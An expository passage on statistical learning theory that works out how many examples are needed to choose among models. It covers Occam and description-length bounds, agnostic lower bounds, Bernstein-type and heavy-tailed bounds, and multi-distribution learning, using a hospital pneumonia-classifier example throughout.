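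But searching for the shortest rule can take a very long time. Haussler proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A faster method considers only the conditions that all the sick patients meet. It repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining healthy patients, until none are left. The resulting rule is at most about ln n times as long as the shortest one. By the same counting argument, this method needs about 1,200 patients, five times as many as an exhaustive search but far fewer than 11,017.

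Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. If a class is learnable in Valiant's sense, and adding a list of exceptions to any rule in the class always gives another rule in the class, then the class also has an algorithm that finds short descriptions. In their version, the length of the description depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

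### Unequal shares of the failure probability

So far every model has received the same share of δ, but the union bound also works with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, the engineers give each model h a positive weight w(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that model a failure probability of δ × w(h). The total failure probability is still at most δ. H can now be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

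For each model, setting the one-sided Hoeffding bound exp(−2nt²/B²) equal to δ × w(h) and solving for t gives the distance allowed to that model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + B √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A binary code supplies suitable weights. Suppose model h has a codeword of ℓ(h) bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The chance that an endless series of fair coin tosses starts with the codeword of h is 2^(−ℓ(h)). The series can start with only one codeword, so these chances add up to at most 1, and w(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) is a valid choice. The term ln(1/w(h)) is then ℓ(h) ln 2, so the model's own description length replaces ln|H|. Equal weights for 1,000 models correspond to just under 10 bits each. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses this bound to argue that very large neural networks can have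 guarantees if their files compress well.

With unequal weights, the engineers should pick the model with the lowest value of the whole right-hand side, rather than the lowest empirical risk. With 2,120 images, the second term is 0.048 for a 10-bit model and 0.085 for a 40-bit model, so they should choose the 40-bit model only if its error rate on the sample is at least 3.7 percentage points lower.

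If δ/2 replaces δ to cover errors in both directions, the three comparisons used for ERM show that the chosen model's risk is within ε of the risk of any given rival h once

n ≥ (2B²/ε²)(ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(2/δ)).

This is 2,125 images for a 10-bit rival and 6,283 for a 40-bit rival. An infinite H contains rivals with arbitrarily long codewords, so no single n is large enough for all of them.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes that this proves simpler theories are more likely to be true. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* observes that the original papers and textbooks make it easy to read the result that way. The proof uses only the weights, so the bound would still hold if the engineers gave the shortest codewords to very complicated programs, though short codewords help only when they belong to models that fit the data. Sutherland (2025) makes a related point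 about the VC dimension in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*. Reversing every model's answers on some fixed, arbitrarily intricate set of images changes neither the VC dimension nor |H|, though the new models may look far more complicated.

### When no model is perfect

In 1992 Haussler extended Valiant's framework to allow for every model in H making mistakes. Each example is a case and its outcome, drawn from any joint distribution, so two patients with identical X-rays may have different diagnoses. A model may also choose an action, such as a treatment or a bet on a horse race, and the loss may be any number in a known interval. The goal is still to choose a model whose risk is within ε of the lowest in H. Theorists call this agnostic learning because, as Sutherland explains, the definition does not depend on whether a perfect model exists.

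The basic formula still applies to a finite H. Haussler contributed the more general setting and bounds for infinite classes of models with real-valued outputs.

Agnostic learning can require much more computation. If some linear classifier makes no mistakes on a sample, a fast algorithm can find one. Kanade (2017) shows in *Agnostic Learning* that when no linear classifier is perfect, no fast algorithm can always find a nearly best one unless randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

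Agnostic learning also needs more data. *PAC Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, describes the increase from 1/ε to 1/ε² as a "quadratically larger" sample. A simple example with coins shows that no proof can avoid this increase.

### Two nearly fair coins

Suppose H contains two models, one that always reports pneumonia and one that never does. The images carry no information about who has pneumonia, and the share of patients who have it is either (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2. Either way, the better model's risk is lower by ε. If the difference is even slightly larger than ε, picking the wrong model counts as a failure, so the learner has to find out which share is correct. This is the same as finding out which way a coin is biased, and Kanade uses such a pair of coins to show that about 1/ε² examples are necessary. A slightly longer calculation also shows how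 this number depends on δ.

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of a sample x of n diagnoses under the two shares. Whichever model a method picks after seeing x, that model is wrong under one of the two shares. The method's two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least S, the sum of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all possible samples. If both failure probabilities are at most δ, then S ≤ 2δ.

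The product P(x)Q(x) equals the smaller of the two numbers times the larger. The larger ones add up to at most 2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))² ≤ 2S.

Because the diagnoses are independent, the sum on the left is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is 2√((1 + ε)/2 × (1 − ε)/2) = √(1 − ε²). Hence (1 − ε²)^n ≤ 2S ≤ 4δ, and

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / ln(1/(1 − ε²)).

For small ε the denominator is close to ε², so the necessary sample size is of order ln(1/δ)/ε². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every method needs at least 161 images. Following the majority of the diagnoses takes about 270, and the direct comparison from Hoeffding's inequality, with one bad model, requires 600.

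The perfect-model case corresponds to a pair of coins that are easier to tell apart. One never shows heads and the other shows heads with probability ε, so a single head identifies the second coin, which usually shows one within a few multiples of 1/ε tosses.

### All labelings of a few points

To see how the number of models matters, which the two coins don't show, suppose X-rays come in d equally common kinds and H contains every way of assigning a diagnosis to each kind. Then |H| = 2^d, so ten kinds give 1,024 models, about as many as in the running example.

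Sutherland first considers the case in which one of these models is perfect. If there are 2n kinds and the sample has n images, the learner sees at most half the kinds. If fair coin tosses set the correct diagnoses, any answer for an unseen kind is wrong half the time, so the average risk is at least 1/4 for any method. The sample must therefore grow in proportion to d, the base-2 logarithm of |H|. This is also why a class with infinite VC dimension has no guarantee that holds for every distribution. To bring in ε, Sutherland makes one kind very common and gives the others a total probability proportional to ε. Seeing half of the rare kinds then takes on the order of d/ε images.

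When no model is perfect, each kind can have its own nearly fair coin. Let the share of patients with pneumonia be (1 + c)/2 for some kinds and (1 − c)/2 for the rest, with the learner not knowing which are which. On average, n/d images show any given kind. Applied to one kind at a time, the calculation with two coins shows that the learner gets it wrong with an average probability of at least (1/4)(1 − c²)^(n/d). Each wrong kind adds c/d to the risk, so the average excess over all d kinds is at least

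(c/4)(1 − c²)^(n/d).

With c = 8ε, this stays above ε until (1 − 64ε²)^(n/d) falls to 1/2. For small ε, that happens when n reaches about d ln 2/(64ε²), which equals ln|H|/(64ε²). The average is over all assignments of the coins, so at least one assignment is this hard.

Together, the two arguments show that the basic formula has the right form for such classes, because the necessary n grows with both ln|H|/ε² and ln(1/δ)/ε². The constants are much less precise. Sutherland quotes a theorem that, for some distribution, the excess risk is at least √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. For ten kinds and ε = 0.1, this rules out only samples of three images or fewer, while the upper bound is more than 2,000.

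### Many models with a small VC dimension

The formula can even have the wrong form when H is large but its models are similar. Labeling d points in every possible way requires at least 2^d models, so the VC dimension is never more than the base-2 logarithm of |H|, but it can be far less. Haussler's example is the class of intervals, such as "size between 5 and 12". No interval contains the smallest and largest of three values without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2 however many possible values there are.

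If an instrument distinguishes a million sizes, there are about 500 billion intervals, and the finite formula gives 6,126 images for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With a trillion sizes it gives 11,652, although the finer scale hardly makes the problem harder. Kanade states a bound of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, which does not depend on the number of sizes. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues brought the VC dimension into Valiant's model in papers of 1986 and 1989.

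### One model or a combination

ERM always returns a model from H, and Zhang remarks that a learner free to return something else can sometimes manage with fewer examples. For example, suppose each of the 1,000 models reports a probability of pneumonia, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 or 0). In 2008, Anatoli Juditsky, Philippe Rigollet and Alexandre Tsybakov showed that any rule returning a single member of H can have an excess risk of order √(ln|H|/n). A suitable weighted average of the members achieves order ln|H|/n.

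The two coins show why. When one model always reports 1 and the other always reports 0, squared loss counts mistakes, so choosing between them takes as many images as before. Their average always reports 1/2, so its loss is exactly 1/4 on every patient. That is lower than the risk of the better model, which is nearly 1/2, and taking the average requires no data.

More generally, for two predictions a and b and an outcome y,

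((a + b)/2 − y)² = (a − y)²/2 + (b − y)²/2 − (a − b)²/4.

When two models have similar risks but often disagree, it is hard to rank them from a sample, but averaging them lowers the risk by a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. When they nearly always agree, their losses are so similar that chance is unlikely to reverse their order.

One way to build a good average is to go through the sample one patient at a time. Before each patient, let L(h) be the total loss of model h so far, give the model a weight proportional to e^(−L(h)/2), and predict with the weighted average. For p and y between 0 and 1, e^(−(p−y)²/2) is a concave function of p. The average prediction therefore has a value of e^(−loss/2) at least as large as the weighted average of the models' own values. That weighted average is also the factor by which the sum of e^(−L(h)/2) over all models shrinks at this patient. Multiplying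 these factors over n patients shows that

e^(−M/2) ≥ e^(−L(h*)/2)/|H|,

where M is the total loss of the successive averages and L(h*) is now the total for the best model over the whole sample. Taking logarithms gives M ≤ L(h*) + 2 ln|H|. The final predictor is the mean of the n successive averages. Because the squared loss is convex, the expected risk of this predictor exceeds that of h* by at most 2 ln|H|/n. For 1,000 models, 139 images bring this bound below 0.1.

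This guarantee holds on average over samples, which is weaker than holding with probability 1 − δ. A combination that beats h* on many samples can do much worse on a few and still have a small average excess. In 2007 Jean-Yves Audibert proved that combinations of this type can have an excess of order 1/√n too often for a high-probability guarantee at the faster rate. His alternative starts with ERM's choice and looks for the best mixture of it with one other model. This achieves the rate ln|H|/n with high probability, and the hospital has to run only two models. Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson reached the same rate in 2009 by using half the sample to discard clearly worse models and the other half to find the best weighted average of the rest.

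These gains depend on the curvature of the squared loss. If the hospital counts wrong diagnoses, the software must answer yes or no for each patient, so it cannot answer 1/2. In the two-coin example, reporting pneumonia for a random half of the patients still has half the excess risk of the wrong model. Doubling the coins' bias cancels that reduction, so a sample of order ln(1/δ)/ε² is still necessary.

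## 1990s to 2009: how the range and variance of the loss change the sample size

Two nearly fair coins are hard to tell apart partly because their losses are 0 about as often as 1, which gives them nearly the highest variance possible for losses between 0 and 1. When losses vary less, their averages get close to their expected values with fewer samples. The basic formula, (2B²/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), doesn't account for this because it describes the loss only by its range B.

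The required sample size is proportional to B², the square of the range, because Hoeffding's proof uses the range only to bound the variance of a loss by B²/4. An average of n independent losses with variance σ² has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If every loss doubles, σ doubles too, so the engineers need four times as many images to keep the same standard deviation. They need no extra images if they also double ε.

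### The range of three common losses

For a loss that counts wrong diagnoses, B = 1. For squared loss, suppose a model's outputs lie between −M and M and the true values between −K and K. The largest difference is M + K, so B = (M + K)². With M = K = 1, B = 4 and the running example needs 33,910 images instead of 2,120. At a fixed ε, the number of images grows with the fourth power of M + K. If outputs and true values both lie between 0 and 1, as with reported probabilities of pneumonia, they differ by at most 1, so B = 1.

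Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 13.8 for one in a million. It has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a bounded range, so it can't give a sample size for cross-entropy.

Mixing a small amount of the uniform distribution into the predictions bounds the log loss. If there are V possible answers, each predicted probability p becomes (1 − α)p + α/V, where α is the small weight on the uniform distribution. Every answer then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). The mixing raises the loss on any example by at most −ln(1 − α), which is about 0.01 when α = 0.01.

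Language models predict the next word or word fragment, typically from tens of thousands of options. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.01, B is ln(5,000,000) ≈ 15.4 and B² is about 238. Choosing among 1,000 such models with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 takes about 504,000 predictions, each from a separately drawn text so that the predictions are independent.

Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the range B only from 13.1 to 17.7, while the most that smoothing can add to the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, choose α by weighing these two effects. The best α in their bound is about C/(1 + C), where C is roughly the length of the model's description divided by the number of words and word fragments in the training data. The best α is therefore smaller when there is more training data per bit of description.

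### Using the variance

In the 1920s Sergei Bernstein proved an inequality that uses the variance as well as the range. For one model whose loss has variance at most σ²,

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2Bt/3)).

The proof is the same as Hoeffding's except for the bound on E[e^(λY)], where Y is the loss minus its mean. Write the exponential as a power series. The linear term disappears because Y has mean zero. The later terms contain E[Y^k]/k!, and E[Y^k] is at most σ²B^(k−2), because Y is never larger than B in size. Comparing the series with a geometric one gives

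E[e^(λY)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λB/3))),

and λ = t/(σ² + Bt/3) then produces the inequality.

Solving the inequality for t gives an error with one term proportional to σ/√n and another proportional to B/n. The second term shrinks faster as n grows, so the variance matters much more than the range in a large sample. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls the term that depends on the range a fast-rate term.

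*Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection* (2008) describes the extension to many models as "completely straightforward". The union bound with t = ε/2 gives

n ≥ (8σ²/ε² + 4B/(3ε)) ln(2|H|/δ).

If all 1,000 classifiers have a loss variance of at most 0.0475, the formula gives 51.3 × 10.6, or 544 images, compared with 2,120 from Hoeffding's inequality. If the variance can be as high as 1/4, the formula gives 2,261 images, slightly more than Hoeffding's inequality.

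Limiting the variance to 0.0475 for every model is a strong assumption. A loss of 0 or 1 with risk r has variance r(1 − r), which is at most 0.0475 only if r is at most 5% or at least 95%. If all 1,000 classifiers err on at most 5% of patients, none is more than 0.05 worse than the best, and the engineers could meet ε = 0.1 by choosing a classifier at random.

The assumption is more useful for losses with intermediate values, because a model can have a high risk and a low variance. For example, a model that reports a probability of 1/2 for every patient always has a squared loss of 1/4, so the variance is zero. Bernstein's inequality also helps when the range is much larger than the standard deviation. If the smoothed cross-entropy of every language model had a standard deviation of at most 3, about 78,500 predictions would be enough instead of 504,000, and the inequality's range term would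 account for less than 3% of them.

### Measuring the variance

Engineers rarely know the variance beforehand, but they can estimate it from the same sample. Jean-Yves Audibert and colleagues published a bound that does this, and Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved its constants. Let V̂(h) be the sample variance, which is half the average squared difference between a model's losses on two different images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

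R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(2V̂(h) ln(2|H|/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2|H|/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Maurer and Pontil first show that the true standard deviation is unlikely to be much larger than the measured one. They then substitute this upper limit into a Bernstein-type inequality and use the union bound to combine the failure probabilities of the two steps. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), estimating the variance loosens the bound relatively little.

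Each model now has its own margin of error. With 2,120 images, a classifier that errs on 5% of the sample has a risk at most 3.3 percentage points above its sample error, compared with 4.8 points under the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. For a classifier that errs on 30%, the new margin is 5.7 points, wider than Hoeffding's.

*Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) points out that Maurer and Pontil's bound stays wider than Bernstein's bound with a known variance, even in very large samples. For 1,000 models the difference is only about 3%, because it comes from Maurer and Pontil's logarithm containing 2|H|/δ instead of |H|/δ.

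Maurer and Pontil also turned the bound into a rule for choosing. Instead of the lowest empirical risk, the learner looks for the lowest value of

R̂(h) + λ√(V̂(h)/n),

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Their example has one model that always has a loss of 1/2 and another whose loss is 0 or 1 with a mean of 1/2 + ε. ERM picks the second model whenever it is lucky on the sample. With ε = 0.1 and 100 examples, that happens about 1.7% of the time. A penalty with λ = 2.5 reduces this to about three in a million, because the second model must then beat the first by 13 points or more on the sample.

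They also ran a simulation with 500 models whose means and variances they drew at random. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, the penalized rule chose better models than ERM, but the advantage was small compared with the best model's risk of about 1/4. They acknowledge that the penalty leads to worse choices if the better models have higher variances.

For the hospital's classifiers, the penalized rule picks the same classifier as ERM. Their loss is 0 or 1, so the sample variance depends only on the empirical risk, and it increases with that risk until the classifier errs on half the sample. The two rules can differ only if the penalty is very strong or every classifier errs on more than half the sample.

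### Variance of the difference between two models

ERM only has to compare each model with the best one, h*, so the variance of a model's loss matters less than the variance of the difference between its loss and that of h*. The variance of this difference is small when the two models usually agree.

Take a classifier h whose risk exceeds that of h* by more than ε. The difference between their losses is nonzero only when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability at most R(h) + R(h*). Using this as a limit on the mean squared difference in Bernstein's argument shows that

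n ≥ (4R(h*)/ε² + 8/(3ε)) ln(|H|/δ)

images are enough for a loss of 0 or 1. The engineers no longer have to assume anything about the other 999 classifiers.

| Error rate of the best classifier | Images for ε = 0.1 | Images for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 265 | 2,641 |
| 5% | 463 | 22,448 |
| 15% | 859 | 62,062 |
| 30% | 1,453 | 121,483 |
| Unknown (Hoeffding's inequality) | 1,981 | 198,070 |

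The numbers in the first row are higher than the 100 and 991 images found earlier for a perfect classifier, because Bernstein's inequality has looser constants than the direct argument. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles how the best error rate affects the sample size for infinite classes of finite VC dimension. Its learner, which is not plain ERM, has an error bound that ranges between the same two extremes, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

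The rate can be fast even when h* makes many mistakes. Krishnamurthy describes a model of random noise in which h* gives the true diagnosis and each recorded diagnosis is wrong with probability η, independently of the image. Where h and h* disagree, h* matches the record with probability 1 − η and h matches it with probability η. The excess risk of h is therefore 1 − 2η times the share of images on which they disagree. The mean squared difference between their losses equals that share, which is the excess risk divided by 1 − 2η.

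More generally, Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, states a "Bernstein condition", which holds if every model h in H satisfies

E[(loss of h − loss of h*)²] ≤ C (R(h) − R(h*))^q

for some constant C and an exponent q between 0 and 1. ERM then succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ 2(C + B^(2−q)/3) ln(|H|/δ)/ε^(2−q).

The sample size grows as 1/ε when q = 1, as 1/ε² when q = 0, and at a rate in between for other values of q. With 10% of diagnoses wrong at random, q = 1 and C = 1.25, so 314 images are enough for ε = 0.1 and 3,137 for ε = 0.01. With 40% wrong, C = 5, and 1,057 and 10,564 images are enough for the same two values of ε.

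*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a short argument for why q = 1 changes the rate. Because of sampling error, ERM can have an excess risk E of about σ/√n, where σ is now the standard deviation of the difference in losses. If σ² is no larger than E, the sampling error shrinks as E does. Substituting σ ≤ √E gives E ≤ √(E/n) up to a constant, so E is at most of order 1/n.

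The exponent q can be between 0 and 1 when some patients are hard to classify. If the probability of pneumonia given the image is well away from 1/2 for every patient, and h* is the best possible classifier, then q = 1. Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov relaxed this condition to allow probabilities close to 1/2 for a small share of patients, and q then depends on how small that share is. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) describes the Bernstein condition as a further weakening of their condition.

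For squared loss, the condition depends on the shape of the class. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) cites a 1998 result that ERM has an excess risk of order 1/n if H contains every weighted average of its members. A finite list of different models never contains all of these averages, which is why averaging the models can help so much. But the paper also shows that ERM can still reach this fast rate if the best single model is at least as good as every average.

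ERM benefits from a high q without taking q as an input, but the engineers cannot use q to choose their sample size, because the condition depends on h* and the true risks, which they don't know. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to several groups of cases at once, with a separate exponent for each group.

*Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) proves that if the distribution stays fixed while n grows, ERM's average excess risk on a finite class eventually falls even faster, at an exponential rate. The proof uses the gap between the best risk and the next best. Once sampling errors are smaller than this gap, ERM almost always picks a best model. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of order 1/ε², which applies to the worst distribution for each n. The exponential rate is of little help if the gap is tiny.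 For a gap of 0.001, the direct comparison from Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 20 million images before ERM reliably finds the best of 1,000 classifiers.

### Losses without an upper limit

Smoothing puts an upper limit on cross-entropy, but there is no similar remedy for a loss that measures money or time. Suppose one classifier's mistakes cost the hospital $1 million for one patient in 10,000 and nothing for the others, so its risk is $100 per patient. A sample of 2,120 patients has an 81% chance of including none of the costly ones, which makes the average cost zero. Otherwise the average is at least $472. One patient can therefore make a good classifier look worse than a bad one. If costs have no upper limit, larger samples can also contain rarer and more expensive cases.

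Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that when all we know is that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality is nearly the best possible guarantee for the plain average. If the variance is at most 1/4, applying Chebyshev's inequality to all 1,000 models takes 2 million examples, as before.

ERM can manage with far fewer if losses are never negative. A sample can make such an average far too high by including one huge loss, but it can make it too low only by missing large losses. If the mean squared loss is at most S, then

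P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2S)),

with no limit on the range. The proof replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the fact that e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for every u ≥ 0.

ERM needs this protection against underestimates for all 1,000 models, but needs protection against an overestimate only for h*. With S = 1/4, ε = 0.1 and δ split equally between the two, protecting against underestimates takes 2,120 examples. Protecting against an overestimate for h* takes 4,000 by Chebyshev's inequality, so 4,000 examples are enough for both.

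Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, extends the guarantee against underestimates to losses with infinite variance. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, extend it from finite classes to infinite ones of limited complexity. Both papers use the ordinary average.

The number of examples needed for h* still grows in proportion to 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises it from 4,000 to 400,000. Estimating the risk with the median of means avoids this factor. The engineers split the sample into k blocks of m examples, average the losses in each block, and take the median of the k averages. One huge loss can distort only the average of the block that contains it.

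Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average is within 2σ/√m of the risk with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k averages can be further away only if at least half of them are. Each average is either further away or not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and shows that this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8).

To choose among the models in H, the engineers pick the one with the lowest median. They need k = 8 ln(|H|/δ) blocks and m = 16σ²/ε² examples in each, or

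n = 128σ² ln(|H|/δ)/ε²

before rounding up. With σ² = 1/4 and the usual values, that is 80 blocks of 400, or 32,000 examples. This is eight times what ERM needs for losses that are never negative, but reducing δ to 0.0005 raises it only to 46,800. The method also works for losses that can be negative.

The number of blocks depends on δ, so the engineers must choose δ before they compute the medians. Lugosi and Mendelson report that no single estimate can have this kind of accuracy for every δ at once if only the variance is known to be finite.

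*Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2025) proves a guarantee that also covers infinite classes, provided a finite set of representatives is close enough on most blocks. The theorem is much too loose for choosing a sample size. It requires at least 7,002 blocks and, for the 1,000 models above, about 72 billion examples, although the simple union bound shows that 32,000 are enough.

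If the variance is infinite, the median of means still works as long as the average of |loss − risk|^(1+a) is finite for some a between 0 and 1. The sample size then grows as 1/ε^((1+a)/a). For a = 1/2 this is 1/ε³, so halving ε takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times when the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound, so no way of estimating a risk from the sample has a better rate.

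## 2017 to 2026: doing well in every one of several known environments

Every sample size so far guarantees a low risk on a single distribution. Now suppose 20 hospitals will use the same classifier and all can supply X-rays, so k = 20. If the engineers pool the images, drawing each one from a randomly chosen hospital, 2,120 images (about 106 per hospital) are still enough to bring the mixture risk within 0.1 of the lowest in H.

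This guarantee is weak for any one hospital. If a single classifier is the best at all 20, an average excess of ε could still come from an excess of kε at one hospital and none at the others. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, kε is 2, which is more than the maximum loss. To reduce kε to 0.1, the engineers need an accuracy of 0.005 on the mixture, which requires about 848,000 images by the basic formula.

If different classifiers are best at different hospitals, even an unlimited pooled sample can lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier example with three hospitals, more pooled data makes ERM more likely to pick the classifier that errs on 35% of patients at one hospital.

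### A union bound over models and hospitals

The direct remedy is to draw m images from each hospital and compute a separate empirical risk for every model at every hospital. Write R_i(h) for the risk of model h at hospital i and R̂_i(h) for its empirical risk there. There are k|H| pairs of a model and a hospital, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

P(some h and i have |R̂_i(h) − R_i(h)| > t) ≤ 2k|H| exp(−2mt²/B²).

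The engineers pick the model whose largest empirical risk is smallest. If every empirical risk is within t of the corresponding risk, the largest of a model's k empirical risks is also within t of its worst-environment risk. The three comparisons used for ERM therefore work as before with t = ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's worst-environment risk is within ε of the lowest in H, provided that

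m ≥ (2B²/ε²) ln(2k|H|/δ).

In the running example this is 200 × ln(800,000) ≈ 2,718.5, so the engineers need 2,719 images from each hospital and 54,380 in total. The union bound over hospitals adds 599 images per hospital, but most of the increase comes from collecting a full sample from each of the 20 hospitals.

A direct comparison reduces this number by about a quarter. Let h* now be the model with the lowest worst-environment risk. A bad model's risk is more than ε above that lowest value in at least one hospital. The engineers avoid the bad model if its empirical risk at that hospital is less than ε/2 below its true risk there, and if the empirical risk of h* is at most ε/2 above its true risk at every hospital. This involves at most |H| + k − 1 one-sided events, so (2B²/ε²) ln((|H| + k − 1)/δ) images per hospital are enough, which comes to 1,985 per hospital and 39,700 in total.

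The factor k remains, and it is unavoidable when the engineers fix equal sample sizes for all hospitals in advance. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) give a lower bound on the order of k ln|H|/ε² total samples for such a plan, because any one of the hospitals might be as difficult as the hardest single distribution, and nobody knows beforehand which one. The engineers can only do better if they look at some data before deciding where to collect more.

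### Learning in rounds

Blum and colleagues showed in 2017 how much this can reduce the number of images needed when some model is perfect at every hospital. The direct remedy already needs few images in that case. A bad model has a risk above ε at one or more hospitals, so the earlier argument for a perfect model applies there, and 100 images from each hospital (2,000 in total) are enough.

Their first algorithm may give different hospitals different classifiers. The engineers first pool enough data to find a classifier whose average risk across the hospitals is at most ε/4. Its risk must then be at most ε/2 at half or more of the hospitals, since otherwise the average would be higher. To identify them, the engineers test the classifier on roughly 1/ε new images from each hospital, ignoring logarithmic factors. They keep it for the hospitals where it misclassifies at most a fraction 3ε/4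 of these images, then repeat the process with data from only the remaining hospitals. If they start with 20 hospitals, at most 10, 5, 2 and then 1 remain after successive rounds, so there are at most five rounds.

The number of images saved depends on k, the number of hospitals. Learning to accuracy ε/4 takes about four times as many images as learning to accuracy ε, so five rounds of learning use about as many images as learning at 20 hospitals separately, not counting the images used for tests. This method therefore saves nothing when k = 20. With 1,000 hospitals, ten rounds are enough, and they use about as many images as learning at 40 hospitals separately.

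A single common classifier is harder to build. A majority vote over the classifiers from all the rounds can fail, because a hospital that leaves after the first round does not affect the later classifiers, and most of them may do badly there. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every hospital. In each round, they group the hospitals by how many of the previous classifiers failed there, and learn from all the groups together. At any given hospital, at least 60% of the final set of classifiers have a risk of at most ε/6. When the majority is wrong about a patient, at least one in six of these good classifiers is also wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most ε.

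When k is no larger than the VC dimension, this takes about (ln k)² times as many examples as learning on a single distribution. Two 2018 papers, *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, reduced the factor to ln k. Neither algorithm estimates the risk of every model at every hospital, which Blum and colleagues proved would require a factor of order k.

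### A game between models and hospitals

Progress on the case where no model is perfect came from game theory. In the game, one player puts weights on the models to lower the loss, and the other puts weights on the hospitals to raise it. The second player's best reply to any model is to put all the weight on the hospital where that model does worst, so the first player is in effect minimizing the worst-environment risk.

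Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, let both players learn from images as the game goes on. All models start with equal weights, and so do all hospitals. The game then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of every block of k rounds, draw one image from each hospital and keep these k images for the whole block.
2. In each round, pick a hospital at random according to the current hospital weights and draw one new image from it. Multiply each model's weight by e^(−η × loss), using its loss on this image.
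3. In the same round, take the kept image from each hospital and compute the models' average loss on it, using the model weights from before step 2. Multiply the hospital's weight by e^(η × loss).

Here η is a small step size, and after every round the model weights and the hospital weights are each rescaled to add up to 1. Models that err lose weight, while hospitals where the current models err gain weight, so they supply more of the new images. After T rounds, the output is the average of the T sets of model weights.

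Hoeffding's lemma explains why this works. Suppose for the moment that the players see exact risks between 0 and 1. Let M be the total over T rounds of the models' weighted average loss, and L(h) the total for one model h. Without rescaling, each round multiplies the sum of the model weights by at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8). After T rounds the sum is still at least the weight of h alone, which is e^(−ηL(h))/|H|. Taking logarithms gives

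M ≤ L(h) + ln|H|/η + ηT/8.

With the best η, the average loss per round exceeds that of the best single model by at most a = √(ln|H|/(2T)). By the same argument for the other player, the average loss per round is below the loss at the worst single hospital by at most b = √(ln k/(2T)).

Let W* be the lowest worst-environment risk of any model in H. The model that achieves it has a risk of at most W* on every mixture of hospitals, so the average loss per round is at most W* + a. The final mixture of models therefore has a risk of at most W* + a + b at every hospital.

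In the real algorithm, single images stand in for the risks, which adds sampling error. For the models, this error is of order √(ln(|H|/δ)/T) after T rounds. For the hospitals it is larger, of order √(k ln(k/δ)/T), because T rounds contain only T/k separate sets of kept images. Both errors fall below ε when T is of order

(ln|H| + k ln(k/δ))/ε².

Each round uses one new image and, on average, one kept image, so T rounds use 2T images on average. Apart from the logarithm, this is (ln|H| + k)/ε² instead of k ln|H|/ε². The terms ln|H| and k are added rather than multiplied because the method doesn't have to estimate how each model performs at each hospital. One image is enough to update the weights of all the models, and k images are enough to compare all the hospitals.

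*Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) describes a version that does not require storing images. The second player sees one image from one hospital per round and uses Exp3, a method for learning when only the chosen option's result is visible. The total number of images is of the same order.

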